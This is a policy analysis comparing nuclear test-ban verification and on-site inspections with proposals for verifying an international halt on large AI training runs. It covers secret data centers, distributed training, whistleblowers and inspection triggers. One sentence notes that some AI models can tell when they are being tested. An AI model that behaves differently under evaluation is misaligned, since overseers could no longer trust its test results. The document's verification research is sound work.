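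China could also do more to answer the charge. Its own seismic stations are probably much closer to the event than the one in Kazakhstan, and their recordings might show where it took place and what caused it. According to PISM, the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to data from its stations. SWP says the lack of a convincing Chinese explanation is a reason to take the accusation seriously. This lack is some reason for suspicion, but an innocent government might also refuse to open its records to a rival.

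Because the treaty was not in force, neither government could use its procedures for consultations or inspections. Osugi suggests that another measure in the treaty, advance notice of large chemical explosions, might have prevented the suspicion. It probably would not have helped here, because the notices cover only explosions above 300 tonnes, and a far smaller chemical blast could have produced a tremor this size.

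In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments had since been holding private talks about China's growing arsenal and American doubts about its compliance. According to a summary of the same report by Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, China denied the tests, the two sides planned another round of talks for October, and they were discussing new ways to verify each other's conduct, not a treaty to limit weapons.

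On October 6, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. Earlier in the year, Rodgers and Bermudez had recommended visits to the American, Chinese and Russian test sites. China and Russia had both declined the Biden administration's invitation to the Nevada site, according to SWP. Visits could make future hidden tests harder to prepare. But visitors trying to learn what happened in June 2020 would need to choose where to look and what to sample, and any short-lived gas would have decayed in the more than six years since.

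## Can a large training run be hidden?

A government could probably hide some AI chips from monitors. Published estimates of how many differ widely, and they are little help in predicting how long a project using those chips would stay secret. Researchers worry mainly that a government might build a secret data center or spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. Both resemble decoupling in nuclear testing, because the government would spend money and effort to weaken the signal that monitors look for.

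### A secret data center

A large state could afford a hidden training run. At the price MIRI quotes, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million and 100,000 cost about $3.1 billion, not counting the building or the power supply. Getting that many chips without anyone counting them is harder than paying for them.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can evade export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 in violation of US rules. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred.

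A government might not be able to hide that many chips under a training halt. MIRI's draft would require tracking every chip from the factory to its data center, which American officials were not doing when they enforced export rules. Many of the smuggled chips may also be in ordinary commercial data centers, which China would have to declare if it joined.

A secret site would still need electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW, enough that surveillance of the power grid might reveal them. They also note that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after four years the same amount of computing would need only about 20 MW. Chips hidden before the agreement would not become more efficient, so a cheat could benefit from this only by acquiring new chips, which monitors would be tracking.

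Outside researchers already learn a lot about large data centers without the owners' help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. In both cases, the images did not match what the companies had announced. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers connected a second Colossus data center to gas turbines that xAI had installed across the state border in Mississippi.

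These sites were "hidden" only in that their owners had published little about them. A government that was building a data center in secret would not publish permits. It could also bar foreign aircraft from flying over, which *How to Catch a GPU* identifies as a particular weakness of aerial surveillance against states. Scher and Thiergart add that evidence of underground construction may not be enough to tell a data center from something else, and analysts have the same trouble with the tunnels at Lop Nor.

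### One run spread over many sites

In distributed training, groups of chips at separate sites work on different parts of the training data and combine their results over slower connections than those inside a data center. Companies research this openly and for lawful reasons, such as a shortage of power at any one location.

Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo method trained models with billions of weights to a similar quality while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered the method in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), and pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control AI by watching large data centers and cloud providers. That assumption fails if loose federations of computers can train powerful models.

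MIRI drafted its treaty with this possibility in mind. The treaty limits unregistered clusters to 16 H100s, and it counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same job. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because AI hardware normally uses much faster links, while almost no internet connection outside a data center is that fast.

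The draft therefore already forbade a secret distributed run, but the rule would be hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small group of chips, the owner could deny that it was connected to a larger network.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarizes a study of this weakness. The researcher reviewed the published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator that extrapolates from them to predict how good a model would be if trained over the internet at a scale nobody has tried.

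Because of the results, MIRI added a second limit to its definition. Owners must now also register a cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that holds a model's weights while the chips work on them. Some chips have more memory relative to their speed than the H100, so a limit on speed alone allowed more of those chips at one site.

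According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost, because a government that badly wants a model can pay twice as much, but each additional site is another place where something can go wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that monitors have a 1-in-10,000 chance of discovering any given site, independently of the others. Their chance of finding at least one is 33% if there are 4,000 sites and 86% if there are 20,000. They would then have to connect that site to the rest of the network, which MIRI thinks an inspection might do.

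MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one to set it up and maintain it, and considers it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep all this secret. That seems right for a frontier-scale model if the simulator is accurate. But the summary gives no margin of error for the fivefold increase and no cost in dollars, and nobody has run the large experiment that would test the prediction. A run only slightly above MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would also need far fewer sites than a frontier-scale one, and therefore far fewer people.

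Better methods could also weaken the effect of the memory limit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) mentions decentralized training as an example of research that governments might prohibit because it endangers verification. Such a ban would be a real loss, since most of the people working on decentralized training are not trying to hide anything.

### Six layers of verification

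*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes how several kinds of evidence could support one another. It divides verification into four checks: that declared computing took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that declared data centers did nothing else, and that nobody has an undeclared cluster. Since a cheater would pick the easiest check to get past, excellent monitoring of declared data centers is worth little if the search for undeclared ones is poor.

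An undeclared cluster could be in its own building or inside a data center that monitors already know about. Baker and colleagues also count chips scattered over many places as one cluster if a single organization controls them. They warn that several small violations could add up to a large one, so they suggest setting a lower threshold for each check.

They propose six layers of verification, each of which would include some way of doing all four checks:

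| Layer | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of their own work | Serious security problems remain unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain unsolved |
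| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff may give inconsistent accounts | Some people can lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages may reveal a project | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Inspections of registered chips would help detect hidden sites by showing whether any chips had gone missing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to the six layers because these sources are less robust.

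The methods cover some of one another's gaps. Records cannot account for chips that disappeared before anyone started counting, but a spy or whistleblower might know where they are. A small, loyal team is less likely to produce a whistleblower, but if it runs one big data center, satellite images may show the cooling equipment. Spreading the chips across more sites makes satellites much less useful but involves more people who could talk.

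According to Baker and colleagues, a cheat could probably get around three of the six layers (the chip features, taps and sensors) until engineers have made substantial progress on them. The other three depend on people and are closer to ready, but they are not very independent of each other. Whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies all need someone inside the project to reveal something, so a government that chose its staff carefully would weaken all of them at once. Intercepted messages and hacking would still give monitors a separate chance of detecting the run.

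### Would anyone talk?

Whistleblowers can tell monitors what a building is for, which no satellite can. Scher proposes offering them financial rewards, asylum for themselves and their families, and secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects. He models the rewards on a program at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. The program gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

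The comparison suggests that rewards can work, but the risks are very different. An American banker who reports fraud can expect the government's protection, while an engineer who reports a secret state project is accusing the government and may have to leave the country first. There would also be no fine to fund the reward, so other governments would have to pay it.

People can report a secret training run only if they know about it. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence still found out from scientists who did know. Technicians looking after a few chips at one site might likewise not know that they were helping with a large training run.

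It would be harder to keep researchers from knowing about the run, and there are not many of them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. A member of MIRI's team guesses that without the top 500 researchers, frontier algorithms would advance at about a third of their present rate. If that is roughly right, intelligence agencies could learn a lot by tracking where a few hundred people work.

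This advantage may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Copies of an AI system are much harder to find than human researchers, and they do not defect. A secret project would still need people to install and repair its hardware, but fewer of its staff would understand what it was doing.

Scher also thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. About half of the algorithmic improvements behind two recent models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them with much more computing power, which is when a secret project is easiest to find.

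Human sources can also cause false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector who had sought asylum in Germany described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his account to make the case for war, and he later admitted he had made it up. Offers of money and asylum would bring in more honest reports about AI projects, and probably more invented ones. Monitors would need a way to check reports before anyone acted on them.

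### How likely is discovery?

Published figures mostly concern how many chips could escape, not how likely monitors are to find them:

| Source | What the figure measures | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Computing power that would escape monitoring under its treaty | 10,000–500,000 H100-equivalents | One researcher's guess |
| *Additional research for Plan A* | Share of the world's AI computing that China could divert without giving the US unambiguous evidence | 0.1–1.4% | The AI Futures Project's model, 80% interval |
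| *How to Catch a GPU* | Chips with no traceable owner | About a million | Production minus chips traced, with an allowance for further tracing |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents | Estimate informed by indictments and press investigations, 90% interval |

The ranges are wide, and the figures measure different things. MIRI's researcher says of his own range, "Nobody knows." He thinks the number would probably be low enough not to be a major concern and would shrink as chips wear out, though he knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. But a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the bottom of his range, could reach MIRI's limit in little more than a day, which makes his optimism harder to share.

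The AI Futures Project's estimate applies to the start of a deal and depends on when that is. According to one reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, secret projects become "much more worrying" if governments wait until AI is rapidly improving itself.

A government deciding whether to sign would most want to know the probability that monitors would find a secret project within, for example, its first six months, because that is the detection probability in Bayes' rule. None of the four figures is that probability. MIRI's "highly unlikely" is an unquantified judgment about one kind of project.

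### How concealed training compares with decoupling

Seismologists have measured how much a cavity can weaken an explosion's signal. AI has had no comparable public trial in which one team hides a training run and another tries to find it. Clymer's satellite classifier only had to find undisguised buildings, and MIRI's figures come from a simulator. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed the ways adversaries might evade verification as a subject for future work. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for teams that try to defeat the proposed systems.

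The lack of large experiments is also a problem for a government that wants to cheat. Just as a government planning a decoupled nuclear test cannot be sure how well its cavity will work, one planning a huge distributed training run cannot be sure how good the model will be. But the government planning the training run can learn more in advance, because companies and universities publish experiments on distributed training.

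A training run also gives monitors more time than an explosion does, and it needs staff throughout. If monitors had an independent 1% chance of discovering a run each day, they would have a 70% chance of discovering it over 120 days. In practice the days are not independent, since a building that looks like a warehouse on the first day will probably still look like one on the last. The extra time helps most with things that can change during the run, such as an employee's loyalty or a machine that breaks and needs an outside repairer.

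The difference is smaller if preparations count. Digging a cavity takes a long time and many workers, and so does building a data center. But after a nuclear test, a country needs time to turn what it learned into weapons, so evidence that arrives months later can still be useful. A finished AI model can be used immediately, so monitors of a training halt would need to find a secret run before it finished.

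## What must happen before inspectors may search for a nuclear test?

Distant instruments cannot always show whether a tremor was a nuclear test, so inspectors sometimes have to visit the site. By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted this, but they disagreed on how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests. The CTBT sets no annual quota. Once it is in force, a government that suspects a test will have to name a particular event, present technical evidence and win at least 30 votes on a council of 51 states before inspectors may search.

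### Three inspections or seven

According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on December 19, 1962, but would accept two or three at most. The United States lowered its figure to ten and then, by February 1963, to seven. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly offered a pool of 30 inspections over seven years, or little more than four a year (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*), but the two sides still did not reach a deal.

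Neither side had worked out its number from seismology. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both figures political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that Washington considered seven necessary to prevent hidden underground tests below five kilotons, but that better seismology had made that demand look unwarranted.

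A fixed quota of inspections was a poor answer because it ignored the number of suspicious events, which mattered more than the quota the two governments were arguing over. Suppose that 100 Soviet tremors a year could have been earthquakes or explosions, and that inspectors chose among them at random. A single hidden test would have had a 3% chance of a visit under the Soviet offer of three inspections and a 7% chance under the American demand for seven. If better seismology had cut the unexplained tremors to 20, three inspections would have given a 15% chance.

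An annual quota of inspections can also run out, and a country could then break the ban without risking another inspection until January. A government with inspections left in December might use them to look at something unrelated to testing.

The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators excluded underground tests from the ban, which removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

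### Making a request

Each inspection under the CTBT must concern a single event. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), any member state may request an inspection of another member's territory, or of a place that belongs to no country, such as the high seas. The CTBTO cannot request one. The only purpose of an inspection is to find out whether a nuclear explosion took place and, as far as possible, who was responsible.

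The request must give the event's estimated time and position, with margins of error, and include all the data behind the suspicion. It must also specify a single continuous area of no more than 1,000 square kilometers, with no two points more than 50 km apart. The requesting state therefore needs to know fairly well beforehand where the event happened. The CTBTO's coordinates for the disputed Chinese tremors of 2020 were more than 100 km from the test site, so one inspection could not have covered both places. No state has to accept two inspections on its territory at the same time, so the Americans would have had to choose between the two places.

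The evidence supporting an inspection request may come from the treaty's monitoring network, from national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors), or from both. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, describes a long fight over this rule. The United States wanted to use any information it had, and pointed out that international inspectors had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national data. Both said they had been victims of false American intelligence, and few other countries had comparable satellites. Russia would accept technical measurements but not intercepted messages or reports from spies.

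The final text allows "relevant technical information" gathered in line with international law, a phrase that negotiators understood to exclude espionage. This compromise makes it easier for other governments to assess a request, but it also means a well-placed informant's report could not justify an inspection by itself.

The treaty urges governments to consult each other before requesting an inspection. One member can ask another to explain a suspicious event, and the other must reply within 48 hours. A government can also send its question through the CTBTO's director-general or the Executive Council, the body of 51 member states that would oversee the treaty. China, India, Pakistan and Israel wanted to make consultation compulsory. In the final text it is voluntary, but a government that skips it must explain why in its inspection request. Open Nuclear Network (2024) notes that consultation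 has received far less attention than the monitoring network or inspections. It deserves more, because a prompt and credible explanation could end many disputes without an inspection.

### Thirty votes out of 51

Negotiators had two ways to handle inspection requests, "red light" and "green light". Under a red-light rule, an inspection would go ahead unless enough council members voted to stop it. Under a green-light rule, it would go ahead only if enough members voted for it.

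The United States wanted a simple decision and early access. Iran was usually closer to China in these arguments, but its draft treaty of February 1996 proposed a red-light rule, under which the first phase of an inspection would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council objected. On a council of 51 that means 39 states, so any 13 could have let the inspectors in by not objecting. But Iran would have required requests to rest solely on the international network's data, which made easy approval less risky for a country that distrusted American intelligence.

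China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Russia all wanted green-light rules, and most of them wanted a two-thirds majority to be required to approve an inspection. China feared spying and interference in its affairs. According to Johnson, Israel worried that hostile neighbors would demand repeated inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona.

American support for inspections also had limits. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in talks on chemical weapons in 1984. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he would accept them, the United States backed away and later proposed a much weaker procedure. Johnson reports two explanations, which may both be true. The original offer may have been insincere, with nobody expecting the Soviet Union to accept it, and American defense and intelligence agencies may have taken the idea seriously only once foreign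 inspectors might arrive.

In May 1996 the chairman of the test-ban talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a green-light rule requiring a simple majority, or 26 votes, to approve an inspection. China said it could not sign a treaty on those terms. It later lowered its demand from two-thirds (34 votes) to about three-fifths, and in bilateral talks it agreed to 30, halfway between 26 and 34.

The treaty requires 30 of the 51 members to vote in favor, so abstentions and absences help the suspected state. Western Europe and North America together hold ten seats, and Eastern Europe holds seven. Even if all 17 supported an American request, it would need 13 more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. This requirement protects states from harassment by one alliance, but a powerful country could also escape inspection by persuading 22 members not to vote in favor.

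### Nine days from request to search

The green-light rule threatened to cause delay, so the negotiators attached strict deadlines to it:

| Latest time after the request | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The director-general acknowledges the request |
| 6 hours | The suspected state receives it |
| 24 hours | All other members receive it |
| 96 hours | The council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors arrive in the country |
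| 9 days | The search begins |

The director-general also asks the suspected state for an explanation, due within 72 hours, so that the council can consider it before voting. Preparations start before the vote and stop if the council does not approve the inspection.

Speed matters because some of the best evidence disappears. An expert group led by the American scientist John Zucca listed what a secret test might leave behind. Aftershocks and radioactive xenon fade quickly, and people can soon hide or alter roads, debris and other traces of their work. Longer-lasting evidence includes craters, underground cavities and rubble, radioactive material below ground, and a radioactive form of argon.

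The treaty's inspectors would listen for aftershocks mainly to narrow the search area. Small cracks and collapses around an explosion can continue after the main tremor, and portable seismometers nearby can locate them much more precisely than a distant station located the original event. Detecting xenon would help inspectors determine whether the explosion was nuclear.

Nine days after a request, about 30% of the initial xenon-133 would remain. China had wanted up to three days of compulsory consultation, followed by up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. After the full 24 days, about 4% would remain. Pakistan doubted that haste was worthwhile because it thought a well-camouflaged test might produce negligible gas and aftershocks. That possibility is a reason not to rely on gas and aftershocks alone, but a weak reason to delay an inspection while they fade.

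The suspected state would hear of an inspection request within six hours and could have more than a week to clean up the site. In that time it could get rid of vehicles and cables, but not a cavity deep underground.

### How the search would proceed

No more than 40 inspectors and assistants may be in the country at once, except during drilling, and none may come from the accusing or the accused state. If they had 1,000 square kilometers to cover, each would have to search at least 25 square kilometers. They may fly over the area for up to 12 hours in total, using binoculars and ordinary cameras. Further flights, with infrared cameras or radiation detectors, require the host country's consent.

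In the first 25 days after the vote, the team may take photographs, measure radioactivity, collect samples of soil, water and gas, and listen for aftershocks. It must then send the council a progress report. If the inspection continues, the team may also look for underground cavities and rubble, using methods such as ground-penetrating radar and seismic surveys in which inspectors create their own vibrations. Drilling for radioactive samples comes last and needs separate permission.

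The treaty uses the green light to start an inspection and the red light to continue it:

| Decision | Rule on the 51-member council |
|---|---|
| Start the inspection | At least 30 must vote in favor |
| Continue after the progress report | Continues unless 26 vote to stop |
| Drill | At least 26 must vote in favor |
| Extend the inspection | At least 26 must vote in favor |

The order reflects a rule that inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods. It grew out of an American proposal for separate phases, which Russia and Britain had opposed because they wanted a single decision. Stopping an inspection is harder than preventing one, so a suspected state that loses the first vote cannot easily end the inspection just because inspectors have found nothing yet.

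An inspection may last up to 60 days from the vote, and the council can add up to 70 more. The first 25 days are also counted from the vote, so travel uses up part of them. The team analyzes samples on site if it can. Any that leave the country go to at least two laboratories, and the host may keep duplicates, which makes it harder for either side to claim later that someone tampered with the samples.

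### Managed access

A site where a country might test a bomb probably holds other military secrets. Rules called managed access let the inspected state protect those secrets while still helping inspectors determine whether a nuclear test took place. The state may cover equipment with sheets. It may also limit a radiation detector to reporting whether particular substances are present, so that inspectors don't learn what else is there. Most buildings stay closed during the first stage, but inspectors may enter those that contain the entrance to a mine or cavern.

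The state may also declare restricted areas of up to four square kilometers each, with a combined limit of 50 square kilometers, or 5% of the largest permitted inspection area. Inspectors may put instruments along the boundary and look at any open ground inside. No point in a square area of the maximum size is more than a kilometer from the edge, so seismometers outside have a good chance of recording aftershocks from within. If inspectors can show that they need to enter, the state must let a few of them in for specific tasks, on terms the two sides negotiate.

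The host has the final say on access, but it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways, and it may not use these rules to hide a violation. The inspectors' report must describe how much access they got. Israel had wanted a right to exclude sensitive facilities from the start, whereas the United States wanted full access with restrictions only as an exception. The final text is closer to the American position, but a determined host could still refuse entry to the one place that matters. The inspectors could only report the refusal, and other governments would have to decide how to interpret it.

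The treaty also protects states from malicious accusations. If the council rejects a request, or ends an inspection, because the request was "frivolous or abusive", it may make the accuser pay for the CTBTO's preparations. It may also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the council. An honest mistake should not lead to a penalty, but the council would decide whether a mistake was honest.

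### Rehearsals in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

No CTBT inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, so the CTBTO has rehearsed inspections in field exercises. It held the first large one at the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, in 2008, and the second near the Dead Sea in Jordan in 2014. In each, inspectors investigated a suspected explosion in an invented country. The Jordan exercise was more technically demanding, and the team tried 15 of the 17 techniques that the CTBTO counts as permitted.

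The CTBTO first planned to hold a third exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025 (*Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), but held it in Namibia a year later. It was scheduled to run from October 10 to November 20, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). The inspectors were to enter through the port of Walvis Bay and set up their base in the coastal town of Swakopmund (Summers, *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*). By mid-October, teams were searching about 900 square kilometers for sites that the organizers had planted (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026).

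An exercise on this scale can test whether the instruments work in desert heat and whether a team can search an area of nearly the maximum size. Oleg Rozhkov, who directs the inspection division, told CTBTO that the scenario would be "as close to a real on-site inspection as possible". *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) points out that some artificiality is unavoidable, partly because the organizers have plenty of time to choose the location. Some of the equipment for Namibia went by sea, which would rarely be possible with a six-day deadline. The host had also volunteered, whereas a real inspection would probably take place in a country that had just argued against it and lost the vote.

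## What would send inspectors into a data center?

No international agreement yet gives inspectors the right to search a data center for forbidden training. Three designs published since late 2025 handle the decision to search differently. Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI, the United States and China would decide together whether to search. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden proposed that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, proposed stationing inspectors permanently inside AI companies.

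| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | The United States and China, by consensus | Credible information from a member state or the treaty's analysts | No specific penalty, but possible sanctions or attack |
| Automatic trigger | A rule that states agree on beforehand | Anomalies in data on power, chip exports and computing | Not yet worked out |
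| Permanent auditors | Auditors already inside the company | Logs, code, messages and conversations with staff | Export controls, or sabotage by the other country |

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice search of a suspicious site. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any member state could request one, and the treaty body's own analysis could also prompt one. The Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could ask for more information, approve the search or drop the matter.

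Once the council called for an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from a member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

These inspectors would arrive much sooner than test-ban inspectors, who could take nine days to begin searching. But because the council acts only by consensus, the United States and China could each veto a search of its own territory, which a suspected state cannot do under the test-ban treaty.

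The draft sets no specific penalty for refusing entry. The council could require extra monitoring, make a violator give up chips or call for sanctions, but again only if both governments agreed. To compensate, each government would run its own verification effort and receive everything the treaty body collected. Any member with credible evidence could also take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. The council would review these afterward. The threat of such actions might discourage refusals, but it is dangerous in ambiguous cases, because a government could attack a site over a suspicion that an inspection might have cleared up.

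Declared data centers would come under a different and better rule. Inspectors and instruments would check them continuously. If the treaty body could not get enough assurance about how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. An owner who withheld evidence would therefore lose the use of the chips immediately, without anyone having to prove a violation. Training runs between the draft's two limits would also need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Challenge inspections would therefore matter most for undeclared sites.

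### Would automatic triggers work better?

Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The convention gives members a right to short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request formal challenge inspections of a violator that a great power protects. A small country that accused an ally of China or the United States, for instance, might damage its relations with that power as well. They conclude that verification cannot depend on a state being willing to accuse another.

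They would instead build a worldwide monitoring network to collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with telemetry that companies volunteer. Anomalies in these data could automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities. A new international organization would employ the inspectors.

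The unused right in the Chemical Weapons Convention fits their argument, but does not show that governments held back because they feared a protector. Governments might also stay silent to protect their intelligence sources, or because a search that finds nothing would embarrass them. And a great power may be willing to accuse its rival. The United States, for example, has accused China of a secret nuclear test. The argument is strongest for smaller countries with powerful allies. MIRI's draft would protect these countries further, because either member of the council could veto an inspection of an ally.

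But automatic triggers could produce many false alarms. Suppose a system tests 1,000 large data centers once a day, and each test has a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm. It would raise 365 false alarms a year. If there were one real violation a year and the system always caught it, only one alarm in 366 would be genuine. Limiting false alarms to 20 a year worldwide would require an error rate of about one in 18,000. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier, by comparison, wrongly flagged about 3% of its short samples of lawful work.

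An international agency could probably handle 365 visits. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. But governments might stop supporting searches that almost never found anything. Many false alarms could also occur at once, for example if a popular new AI product changed the pattern of computing at hundreds of data centers in the same week.

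In a more sensible design, an alarm would lead first to a request for records, and to a search only if the owner could not explain the anomaly. False alarms would also do less diplomatic harm if no government had accused another. Governments that fixed the rule in advance would commit themselves to inspecting at a known false-alarm rate, which is the solution Avenhaus found in his model of arms control.

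Rival governments would still have to agree on what triggers an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave how to set the triggers, and the details of access, to future work. They also expect inspection procedures to need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Governments could argue over every revision, so automatic triggers would move some of the political conflict from accusations to the choice of threshold.

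Some warning signs also need human judgment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that says it used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Scher suggests testing AI models for unexplained improvements, since a halt is supposed to stop models from getting better. An improvement would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because researchers cannot reliably predict how capable a given amount of training will make a model. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them.

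### Permanent auditors

Choussat and Khoja's Whole-Lab Inspection would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside the leading AI companies of both countries. They could examine the hardware, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and telemetry, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. The inspectors could look first at the jobs using the most computing power and have AI systems search the rest for possible violations.

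People with this much access could check compliance with rules that power meters can't verify, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. They would also have a good chance of noticing a large unapproved training run at the company. But Choussat and Khoja cite no trial or error rate, and the auditors would see only companies that governments already knew about. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data, all of which have the gaps described earlier.

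The precedents are encouraging but limited. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but those inspectors work for the plant's own government. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams checked what left the gate, but Scher and colleagues note that the treaty did not let them inside. Letting a rival government read a company's internal messages would go much further.

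Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A company could hire away the best inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audit it describes is not yet feasible. It would combine surprise visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

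Choussat and Khoja think that if a country refused to admit auditors or later expelled them, its rival could still slow the country's AI development with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These measures would be a poor substitute for inspection because the rival would still not know what the country was training, and the attacks could start a wider conflict.

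### What a finished run leaves behind

Years after an underground nuclear test, inspectors may still find a cavity, rubble and radioactive material. A training run leaves nothing comparable. Its main product is a file of model weights, and even a trillion weights can fit on a single disk. With 24 hours' notice of an inspection, the owner would have more than enough time to copy the file to another country and delete the original. Searching vehicles at the gate would not stop a copy from leaving over the internet, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments may want to monitor network traffic jointly.

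The chips would be harder to remove, but their presence shows only how much computing was possible. Inspectors would need records or interviews to learn what the chips did.

Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a secret project may leave records. Scher proposes international warrants to search buildings, files and computers. A judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve each warrant. This would protect the country from foreign overreach and make it harder for its own authorities to go easy on a local company. But a warrant is useful only if investigators know where to look and the files still exist when they arrive.

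Records are better evidence if the owner cannot change them after coming under suspicion. Scher suggests that companies could keep a signed ledger of their software code for later audits. International inspectors could also install their own cameras to show whether anyone had removed or modified chips. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of everything passing through a data center's gates could be ready in under two years. The IAEA monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. These measures don't help at a secret site, where none of them would be in place.

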